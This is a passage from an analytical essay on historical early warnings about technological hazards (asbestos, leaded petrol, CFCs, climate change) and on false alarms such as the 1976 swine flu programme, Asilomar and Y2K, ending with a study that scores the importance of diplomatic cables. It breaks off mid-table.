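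European Union imports of asbestos stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and fell to 100,000 by 1993. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999. Effective action came in the 1980s and 1990s, more than eighty years after Deane's warning. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, but even half that number would be a strong reason to have acted earlier.

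Some accounts date the first warning about asbestos to 1898, but Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, place the early warnings in the 1930s. An analyst gets the earlier date by counting an inspector's observations as a warning and the later one by requiring a health study. Thomas Legge, a former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories, was already looking back in 1934 when he wrote that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". He added that he was judging "in the light of present knowledge", a qualification that later writers often omit.

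### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault that limited their power. The first warning of a danger to the public came in October 1922, when William Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, wrote that lead dust from exhausts might collect in busy streets and become a serious menace to health. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the manufacturers about this. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data, and that he expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923.

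In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (Needleman, 1997) reports that psychosis broke out in all three plants making the additive, tetraethyl lead. The deaths drew attention to lead, but they were poor evidence about exhaust fumes because the men had handled a liquid 1,000 times more concentrated than the mixture sold to drivers. Time's *Tetraethyl Lead*, published the week after the deaths, distinguished the danger in the factory from the possible dangers of handling the petrol and of breathing exhaust, the last of which "concerns the entire public".

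By the following spring, newspapers were covering the argument. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on poison gas, estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would settle on New York's Fifth Avenue. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Midgley joked about the health concerns and insisted that nothing else could prevent engine knock.

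Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Its purpose, according to the title of the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), was to determine whether making, distributing or using leaded petrol raised "a public health question". Henderson repeated his warning. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons, argued that a factory can control its lead dust but nobody can control the exhaust from every car. Frank Howard, representing the company that sold the additive, called it an apparent "gift of God" that would conserve oil. Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, said the company would stop selling it if somebody showed that it actually harmed the public.

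According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, public health scientists also insisted that there were alternatives to lead, which General Motors vehemently denied. Midgley knew that there were, since he had promoted blends of petrol and alcohol a few years earlier. Alcohol had a disadvantage, because it had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, compared with about one part in 1,000 for lead. But officials could not easily compare the two for themselves, and Midgley's office files did not open to the public until 1991. Historians can now show that the company understood the alternatives, but they should not assume that Cumming did.

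The company had already suspended sales, and the conference left the decision to a committee of experts whom Cumming would appoint. The committee spent about seven months comparing 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom used leaded petrol. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, provided that manufacturers followed safety rules, and sales resumed that year. The committee also cautioned that longer experience or much wider use might reveal slow poisoning, and urged the government to continue the research.

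A reasonable official who read that report could have allowed leaded petrol provisionally while continuing to measure its effects. Instead, the government left most of the research to the industry for about forty years. Kehoe led that research, and Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the industry's "designated spokesman". Criticism of what happened after 1926 depends less on hindsight than criticism of the decision itself, because the committee had written down what the government should do next and the government did not do it.

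Effective action began in the 1970s, about fifty years after Clark's letter. Regulators had one reason to remove lead because it ruined the new catalytic converters, but the US Environmental Protection Agency also ordered phased reductions on health grounds. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, industry challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. By 1986 American limits had removed nearly all the lead from petrol. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the European phase-out under an international protocol to 1998–2005.

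British officials were still being reassured about lead in 1980. Sutton's history for Chemistry World quotes a researcher who had found only a few micrograms of lead in a cubic metre of street air and no firm evidence of a significant health problem. An official report reached the same conclusion that year. By then the dispute was about whether small amounts of lead lowered children's intelligence without making them visibly ill. Henderson and Hamilton had expected recognisable lead poisoning, so they were right about the exposure but did not foresee its main effect. The case also limits Parson's rule that societies manage familiar mechanisms of harm fairly well. Doctors had known that lead was poisonous since Roman times, but the effect of small doses on children was new to them.

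### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants at the end of the 1920s. CFCs replaced ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which were toxic or flammable. In 1930 he inhaled the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

Scientists in 1930 knew that the ozone layer existed, and that year the mathematician Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight forms it. But nobody had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, and nobody could measure traces of CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock did so around 1970. An official in 1930 could reasonably have concluded that CFCs would save lives, and they probably did save some in people's kitchens.

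Some writers think that people could have known sooner. The agency's preface mentions that "some may argue that important clues were missed earlier", but doesn't identify them. Joe Farman, one of the discoverers of the hole in the ozone layer, writes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society was hurrying so fast that it "overlooked indications" of a dead end. His view deserves attention, but people in 1930 can be faulted for missing an indication only if they could have understood it then. The most likely missed indications date from around 1970. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* records fears in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic aircraft would harm the ozone layer, and Lovelock was finding CFCs in the air at about the same time. Even then, according to The Conversation, scientists thought the gases were harmless and useful for tracing how air moves around the world.

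The agency suggests treating persistence, the tendency of a chemical not to break down, as a warning sign in its own right. Chemists in 1930 knew that CFCs were very stable, so they could have applied this standard without knowing that CFCs damage ozone. But they had chosen the gases partly for their stability, and the idea that stability might be a danger comes in large part from what happened with CFCs.

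In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Later that year they proposed a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that such aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and that North American companies had eliminated them by 1978 except for essential uses. Most other countries did not follow, although they had the same scientific papers. The American ban is good evidence that they could have done the same.

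Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. According to INCOIS's *Environmental damage from CFCs*, it required them to halve CFC production by 2000, and a 1990 amendment called for production to end by that year. Farman and his colleagues had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but The Open University's *The agreement to protect the ozone layer* points out that governments reached agreement before anybody had evidence linking the hole to CFCs. Effective action began in North America four years after the 1974 warning about CFCs, and elsewhere thirteen years after it.

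Willi and colleagues calculated that if the whole world had acted in 1975, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the polar regions would have peaked about 30% lower, and the ozone hole would have closed about 25 years earlier. The hole would still have formed, because companies had already released too much gas before Molina and Rowland published their work. The climate benefit would have been equivalent to avoiding about 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

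Their calculation makes early action look somewhat easier than it was. They describe their substitutions as consistent with the technology of the mid-1970s, yet they base their assumption that manufacturers could have halved the use of CFC-12 in insulating foam from 1975 on a German announcement of December 1989. They also assume that all use of another gas, CFC-113, ended in 1975, although the replacement they cite dates from 1988 and could replace only half of it. Engineers might have found these methods sooner if governments had demanded them, but nobody in 1975 could have counted on that. The largest saving, from aerosols, doesn't depend on these later methods.

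They do not call the actual delay unreasonable. In the mid-1970s many scientists still doubted the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, nobody had produced a credible estimate of the costs, and forecasters expected no noticeable damage until the middle of the 21st century. A reasonable official could have concluded that CFC spray cans were worth giving up at once, because substitutes were cheap, and that refrigerators could wait for more research. American policy was close to this.

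### Scoring the decision points

| Decision point | Open option | Probable effect | Recorded warning | Evidence that set the moment apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1898–1906 | Yes, surveys and dust control | Probably less lung disease, by an unknown amount | Yes, with controls described in France | Weak |
| Asbestos, after 1930 | Yes | Large | Yes, from a government study | Strong |
| Leaded petrol, 1925–26 | Yes, since sales had stopped | Uncertain, as sales might have resumed later | Yes, including the danger to the public | Strong for factories, weak for streets |
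| CFCs, around 1930 | Yes, but the older gases were dangerous | Very large | None found | None |
| CFCs, 1974–78 | Yes, for aerosols | A smaller ozone hole and earlier recovery | Yes, with the option stated | Fairly strong |

Asbestos after 1930 is the best example of a missed decision point, although writers more often quote the warning of 1898. CFCs around 1930 fit Collingridge's dilemma almost exactly, because they would have been easiest to stop when nobody had a reason to stop them.

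### How the agency found its warnings

The European Environment Agency chose its 2001 cases from "well-known hazards" whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. It asked each author when the first credible scientific warning of potential harm came, what the authorities and others did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what people could learn. The first question is the closest the agency came to defining an early warning, and it left each author to decide which warnings were credible. The agency did not specify how many people had to find a warning credible, or when.

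The authors searched backwards from known harms, as their instructions all but required. This is a good way to find out how long a government ignored a warning, but it can't show how many equally credible warnings about other substances turned out to be wrong. It also encourages authors to date the first warning earlier, because they can read a vague early remark in light of what came later.

The agency anticipated some of these objections. It asked its authors to base their conclusions on "the spirit of the times" and not on "the luxury of hindsight". It disclosed that many of them had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote about the ozone layer, for example, and Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency argued that it had approached them because they knew the subjects thoroughly, and it expected respected scientists to be as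 objective as possible. It also looked for cases in which governments had acted on a false alarm and invited industry representatives to submit some, but no suitable examples emerged. The agency also heard about an American book with some 25 examples, and it invited the people who had recommended them to present the strongest half-dozen. By the agency's account, they did not accept because the examples proved too weak on closer examination.

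These answers are honest, but only the search for false alarms addresses the problem of selection. Research on hindsight bias gives little reason to think that telling authors to avoid hindsight will work. Disclosing an author's involvement in the events helps more, because readers can allow for it. Maynard, who reviewed the 2001 volume for a medical journal, agreed that some early warnings should clearly have received more attention but found other cases "a little less clear".

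The European Environment Agency used seven questions to structure the case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), had outside experts review them, and added a chapter on false alarms. The editor chose the topics with advice from the editorial team, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. Irving Selikoff, whose studies in the 1960s helped to establish the dangers of asbestos, co-founded the academy. Such advisers know which valid warnings were ignored, but they have spent less of their careers on false alarms.

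### Climate change and the 1980s

The 2013 volume contains a clear example of a scientific finding that seems to have become a warning only in hindsight. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first credible warning about burning fossil fuels to 1897, shortly after the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But they also report that Arrhenius was not alarmed, because he was more concerned that Scandinavia might get colder. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar connected rising carbon dioxide with warming that had already happened, but his colleagues doubted his measurements.

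The evidence became much stronger after that. Regular measurements of carbon dioxide began in the late 1950s and showed a clear rise by 1970. In the early 1960s, scientists' estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide still ranged from less than 2°C to nearly 10°C. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

In "Losing Earth", which filled an issue of the New York Times Magazine in August 2018, the journalist Nathaniel Rich argued that the world had, and missed, an excellent chance to solve the climate problem between 1979 and 1989. In his account, scientists already understood the essentials, politicians of both American parties were interested, and the oil industry had not yet organised its opposition. That period ended with a conference in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in November 1989. Many governments were ready to commit to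 freezing emissions, but the United States, supported by Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, prevented a binding commitment.

Critics replied that Rich had mistaken interest in the problem for political power. The writer Naomi Klein argued that the late 1980s were about the worst possible moment for climate action, because governments were then most committed to free markets and least willing to regulate large industries. Robinson Meyer, in The Atlantic, objected that Rich put too little blame on the Republican Party and the fossil-fuel industry. On this view, nobody came close to stopping climate change, because the people who could have done so never intended to.

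The critics have the stronger case about what a freeze would probably have achieved. It would have needed ratification, enforcement, the cooperation of fast-growing economies and then much deeper cuts, since carbon dioxide keeps accumulating even when emissions stop rising. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits. But that vote came after years of industry lobbying, so it is weak evidence of what senators would have accepted in 1989. The critics also know that the politics failed, which makes it easy to conclude that failure was inevitable. Ronald Reagan's government signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so a conservative administration could accept a binding environmental treaty, at least when a few companies made the product and substitutes were expected soon.

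The warnings of the 1980s therefore support a weaker claim than Rich's. Governments could recognise the danger, and some could probably have begun to limit emissions earlier, but there is little evidence that they came close to stopping climate change. Their chance to act also continued after Noordwijk, because any later cut in emissions would have reduced the warming, although each year of delay made it harder to keep that warming small.

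## Warnings that came to nothing and harms that were averted

Asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels all did harm, so a list of such cases cannot show how often equally good warnings were not followed by harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes, only five of which describe precautionary action. It treats those five as support for precaution rather than as false alarms.

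### Four possible outcomes

Suppose companies introduce 100 new chemicals, 10 of them dangerous. Assume for now that nobody acts on any warning, so every dangerous chemical does harm. The numbers are invented.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gave a warning | 9 | 30 |
| Nobody gave a warning | 1 | 60 |

The hit rate is the share of real dangers that someone warned about beforehand, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a real danger in which someone gave a warning anyway, here 30 out of 90, or 33%. A historian who studies only the harmful chemicals sees only the first column of numbers, which would be the same whether the false-alarm rate were 3% or 93%.

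A list of missed decision points can't be used to measure the hit rate, the share of harms that someone warned about. The four-part test requires a recorded warning, so it excludes cases like CFCs in 1930, when nobody is known to have given one. A hit rate calculated from the list would therefore always be 100%.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, because nobody writes the history of a harmless chemical that raised no concern. Instead, researchers usually calculate the share of warnings that were false. In the example this is 30 out of 39, or 77%, much higher than the false-alarm rate because most of the chemicals are harmless.

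### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

The agency's 2013 volume includes a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which presents research from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references and websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them in a few books.

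They then checked whether each case was a "regulatory false positive". To qualify, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They set the minimum for high confidence at 67%, using a scale from climate science. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on reviews by national agencies, and then on journal articles. Counting the entries in their full list gives these totals:

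| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban and required meat producers to use less. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm, because the cancer risk was real even though a ban might have done harm.

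The best documented of the four genuine cases began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. New strains often infected a few people late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. Two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested that one was due. Leading experts met and unanimously supported mass vaccination, and in March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

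About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others, and the government suspended the programme. It also paid out $83 million after more than 4,100 lawsuits.

Hansen and Tickner avoid outcome bias by judging the decision on what scientists knew and how many people might have died, and they think it was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight. But one member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested an alternative at the time, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this, although a few members reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too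 long. They had some reason to worry, since only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks of 1957. Still, the idea deserved a proper discussion, because storing the vaccine would have let officials change course much more easily.

The other three cases did less damage:

- **Saccharin.** In 1977 American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that it does not affect people in the same way.
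- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after a review found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected this plant disease to destroy much of the crop. The disease did return but caused less damage, probably because of the weather.

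Only saccharin and food irradiation involve a possible danger from a technology. The flu and the blight were natural threats, so they are less relevant to warnings about technologies.

### What the count of four measures

The four genuine cases are 4.5% of the 88. Adding the 11 alarms that did not lead to regulation raises the share to 17%. The second figure is approximate, because Hansen and Tickner did not show that all 11 concerned harmless products. One of the products was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

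The definition of a false positive excludes false warnings that regulators ignored. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Several large studies found no link, and health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. The warning was false and vaccination rates fell in the United Kingdom, but the case doesn't count as a false positive because it didn't lead to needless regulation.

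The requirement for high confidence also keeps the count low, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner observe that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. They therefore classed many possible false alarms as undecided. Without the 32 undecided cases and the 13 in which the critics had defined the risk too narrowly or ignored a trade-off, 43 cases remain, of which 15 (35%) were false positives or unregulated alarms. If all 32 undecided cases also proved harmless, false positives and unregulated alarms would make up 53% of the full list.

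The 88 cases are complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings or of harmless products, so none of these percentages is a false-alarm rate. A strict standard was met by 4.5% of the complaints, and that share could be the same whether regulators usually reacted to real dangers or to imaginary ones.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives "is misplaced" and that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators neglected. But nobody used the same method to count neglected dangers and needless regulations. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards for its case studies, while the 88 alleged false positives came mostly from books that accused regulators of overreacting.

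Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the more damaging objection that the study of the 88 cases labelled many highly uncertain risks as real even when nobody had demonstrated harm or the potential for it. He says the study sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. By these criteria, even a non-existent risk could count as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

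If Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the undecided cases, though that alone would not make them false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but remain confident in their main findings. Their evidence refutes the claim that all 88 cases show overreaction, because the list includes acid rain, global warming and the depletion of the ozone layer. It gives much weaker support to the claim that regulators could respond to more warnings without making more mistakes. Hansen and Tickner say that agencies are slow to act and often prioritise avoiding needless regulation. Agencies that act only on strong evidence will rarely regulate needlessly, but they would probably do so more often if they also acted on weaker evidence.

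### Counting from the warnings

A better method is to start with a set of warnings and find out later which were right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur did this. Mazur used 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, all identified by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless. He judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so 42% were false. This is a rough estimate because there were only 31 cases, and like the 77% in the invented example, it is a share of warnings, not a false-alarm rate.

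Mazur also found that valid warnings usually differed from mistaken ones early on. They more often came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaign groups, and from periods without many other health scares in the news. The amount of media coverage did not help to distinguish them. This is useful evidence for the last part of the four-part test, because officials could have checked where a warning came from before they knew the outcome. But Mazur found the pattern after he knew which warnings were valid, so it would need testing on new cases. Resources notes that Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT did not fit the pattern, because she was writing as a journalist and other alarms had recently been in the news.

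Lawless's list includes only warnings that became public controversies. Historians are more likely to recover a forgotten memo from a ministry's files if its warning proved right. If they could also count every private warning, the share of false warnings would probably be well above 42%.

### When a successful warning looks false

So far, the table of outcomes has left out the possibility that people act on warnings. If they do act and prevent the harm, a correct warning ends up in the same cell as a false alarm, because in both cases somebody gave a warning and no harm followed. An analyst who classifies warnings by what happened next will count the most useful ones as false alarms.

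The opposite error is just as easy to make, because after a false alarm anyone who supported the precautions can say that they worked. To tell a false alarm from an averted harm, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the precautions, and that estimate is just as uncertain as estimates about missed decision points. The best evidence comes from places that took no precautions, or from what happened when people relaxed them.

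### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned experiments with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. He later explained that he postponed them because several scientists feared that bacteria carrying this DNA might escape and give people cancer.

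In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to some of this research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted guidelines based on their recommendations.

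The feared epidemics never happened. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists carried out millions of experiments over the next twenty years without any documented danger to public health. Both had helped to organise the meeting, but they accepted that those who had seen no risk at all had been right.

The precautions probably don't explain this safety record. Regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, yet the harm still did not appear. Researchers also discovered that organisms exchange DNA in nature. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) adds that one safeguard was weaker than people believed. Biologists had developed bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, but the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later showed that these bacteria could survive on nutrients from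 other bacteria. If escaped bacteria had been very dangerous, this safeguard might not have prevented harm.

This evidence applies to ordinary laboratory research. It shows much less about some especially dangerous experiments, which were off limits under the Asilomar recommendations. The Asilomar meeting also deliberately left out biological weapons.

Grace found that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but came to regard the restrictions as a mistake. Berg said 25 years after the meeting that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had no data, and that caution had been sensible. He had been less certain in 1977, when an interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations quotes him as saying that it was right "in that time and place", but that he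 did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

The organisers had not predicted a disaster. Berg told Grace that they thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. He was recalling this long afterwards, but their 1975 summary supports his account. It acknowledged that future research might show many of the dangers to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. A warning of a 2% chance of disaster can be right even if the disaster doesn't happen. To test such warnings, researchers would have to collect many of them and see whether disaster followed about one time in fifty.

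The precautions seem to have caused a moderate delay in the research. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates the delay at two or three years at most. Walters served on the committee that oversaw the rules, so he had a reason to defend them. Strict precautions can also delay the discovery that a danger is imaginary. Fredrickson writes that the rules limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

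Asilomar also shows how much the four-part test depends on selecting cases by outcome. The 1974 letter turned out to be a false alarm. If scientists had ignored it and an engineered bacterium had killed thousands of people two years later, historians looking at the same evidence would have found a public warning from leading experts, a specific and practical alternative, and a new technique that made the moment stand out. It would have been a better example of a missed decision point than most real ones.

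### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Some people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on finding and repairing these programs before that date, and very little went wrong.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) put the worldwide cost of Y2K at hundreds of billions of dollars and judged most of it unproductive or misdirected in retrospect. He relied mainly on a comparison between countries, arguing in a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way*, that those where people had done almost nothing were unaffected and that this was clear evidence others had overstated the risk. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* likewise names Russia and China among the countries that spent little and had few problems.

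Quiggin wrote articles mocking the scare in 1999, so his scepticism did not come from hindsight. His comparison is good evidence against the more extreme predictions, but it doesn't show that the repairs were useless. Countries that spent little may have depended less on computers, used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, or fixed small failures as they appeared.

The Y2K fault was real. The Irish Times reports that it disabled an American spy satellite for a few days, despite all the preparation. Rankin (2000) argued in *Y2K*, an online column published on 6 January, that the benefits of the repairs had exceeded their costs. But a column published so soon after the event cannot establish how much damage the repairs had prevented.

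Governments did little to study the Y2K problem. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin complains in *Y2K* that there was almost no serious research into the size of the problem or the costs and benefits of different responses. The United States produced a 30-page report, which called the repairs a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed. Comparing these businesses with organizations that made repairs in advance is more useful than comparing countries, because the businesses that waited relied on the same banks and power companies as everybody else. It still doesn't show that the banks and power companies could have waited too, since their failures would have affected far more people.

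The repairs probably prevented some real failures, but people probably spent much more than they needed to. The warning was therefore partly right and partly exaggerated, which a table can't show if it counts the warning only as a hit or a false alarm. Organisations could have provided better evidence by running unrepaired copies of their programs with the date set forward and publishing the results. Supporters of the repairs said that tests had revealed many faults, but Quiggin dismissed these reports as anecdotes because nobody had done proper research.

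### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

Histories of risky technologies also tend to leave out decision points at which people chose restraint. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected a long list of possible cases in which people delayed a technology, abandoned it or never built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned.

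He argues that people underestimate how often such restraint happens, because a dangerous weapon that exists is much easier to remember than one that nobody built. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This resembles creeping determinism, except that people see the absence of a technology as inevitable.

But some of these technologies were unprofitable or did not yet work, so leaving them alone took no restraint. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost popularity partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. The poor batteries of the time seem a more likely explanation, although the two are hard to separate because electric cars' short range contributed to their image. Nuclear-powered aircraft are another doubtful case, since Maas himself says they were cancelled because of their cost as well as their risks.

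Maas calls his examples candidates and acknowledges that the motives are often unclear. Letters and minutes from the time could show whether officials discussed the danger or only the budget. Nuclear weapons programmes are among his better examples, because after 1945 every government knew the weapons worked. But a government may still have abandoned its programme because of cost or pressure from an ally.

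The survey is good evidence that people sometimes turn away from technologies that others thought inevitable, but it can't show how often, because that would require a matching count of technologies that people could have stopped but chose to develop. It also doesn't show that the warnings about the abandoned technologies were right, because nobody built them and saw what harm they did.

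## Whether people can tell at the time which events will matter

Officials have to decide how to respond to warnings before they know which ones will prove right. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto gave a reason to think that even with perfect information about the present, they could not know which events will matter. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened and everything that people are now doing and thinking. Danto argued that the chronicler still would not know how important an event was, because its importance depends on its later consequences.

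*What did Danto show?*, a critical paper on Danto's argument, discusses his example of the Thirty Years War. When rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window in 1618, a chronicler could have recorded the incident perfectly, but could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew the fighting would last thirty years. Danto called statements like this, which describe an event by referring to a later one, "narrative sentences".

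Claims about missed decision points are also narrative sentences. We can reasonably say now that "Lucy Deane gave the first warning of the asbestos disaster in 1898", but she could not have said so herself because the disaster was still to come. She could say that the dust was already injuring workers' lungs. An analyst has to work from that narrower statement to judge what her readers could have recognised.

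Danto's argument rules out certainty about an event's importance, but officials usually need only to judge whether one danger is more likely or more serious than the others they face. Evidence available at the time can sometimes help with that, as the schedule of multiple-warhead missile tests did in 1969.

*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons people may fail to see what an event means. Sometimes the outcome is still undecided, as in Prague in 1618. In other cases the facts already exist, but people lack the idea needed to understand them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils without noticing the plain signs that a glacier had shaped it. The case of CFCs in 1930 is similar to Darwin's, since chlorine could already destroy ozone but nobody had worked out the chemistry.

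The paper concludes that Danto's point has negligible practical importance, because everybody knows that some explanations have to wait for later events or new ideas. But the point seems to matter when assigning blame. Chemists might have discovered the danger of CFCs sooner with more research, whereas no research in 1618 could have established how long the war that began that year would last.

### Two million diplomatic cables

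In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested how often people judge importance correctly in practice, which Danto's argument doesn't show. They used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979, most of them about routine matters such as travel schedules. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy.

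The researchers used the labels each cable's sender had attached to estimate how important the cable had seemed at the time. Two historians read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 labels that seemed to indicate importance or the lack of it. A "Cherokee" label, which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the cable's score, as did a high secrecy classification. Labels for administrative or routine business lowered the score.

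The researchers then measured how well a high score predicted the historians' choices. Precision is the share of high-scoring cables that the historians chose. Recall is the share of the chosen cables that had scored high, so it measures the same thing as a hit rate. Anyone can get perfect recall by marking every cable as important, but precision will then be terrible. The F1 score combines the two:

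F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. For example, if precision is 10% and recall is 90%, F1 is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

Risi and Sharma began with the chosen cables and an equal number of others picked at random, then added more of the others until they included the whole collection. The last column of the table gives the score for marking every cable as important.

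| Other cables for each chosen one | F1 using the senders' labels | F1 for marking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (whole collection) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The labels always beat marking every cable as important, but their F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.05 even though the diplomats' judgment stayed the same. An invented example shows why. Suppose a scoring rule picks out 80% of important cables and 5% of unimportant ones. With 100 of each, it picks out 80 important cables and 5 unimportant ones, so its precision is 94%. With 100 important cables and 113,200 unimportant ones, it picks out the same 80 important cables but also 5,660 unimportant ones, so its precision drops to 1.4%.

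An analyst who compares a prescient memo with one forgotten memo from the same year can see the difference fairly easily, as in the table's first row. The officials who received the prescient memo along with everything else had the harder task shown in the last row.

### What the trained model added

Risi and Sharma also built a rough version of Danto's chronicler. They trained a computer model on the subjects and text of the cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the historians' later choices, and tested it on the cables from 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of the 321,654 test cables.

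| Cables of 1979 | Marked important and chosen | Marked important but not chosen | Chosen but not marked important | Precision | Recall |
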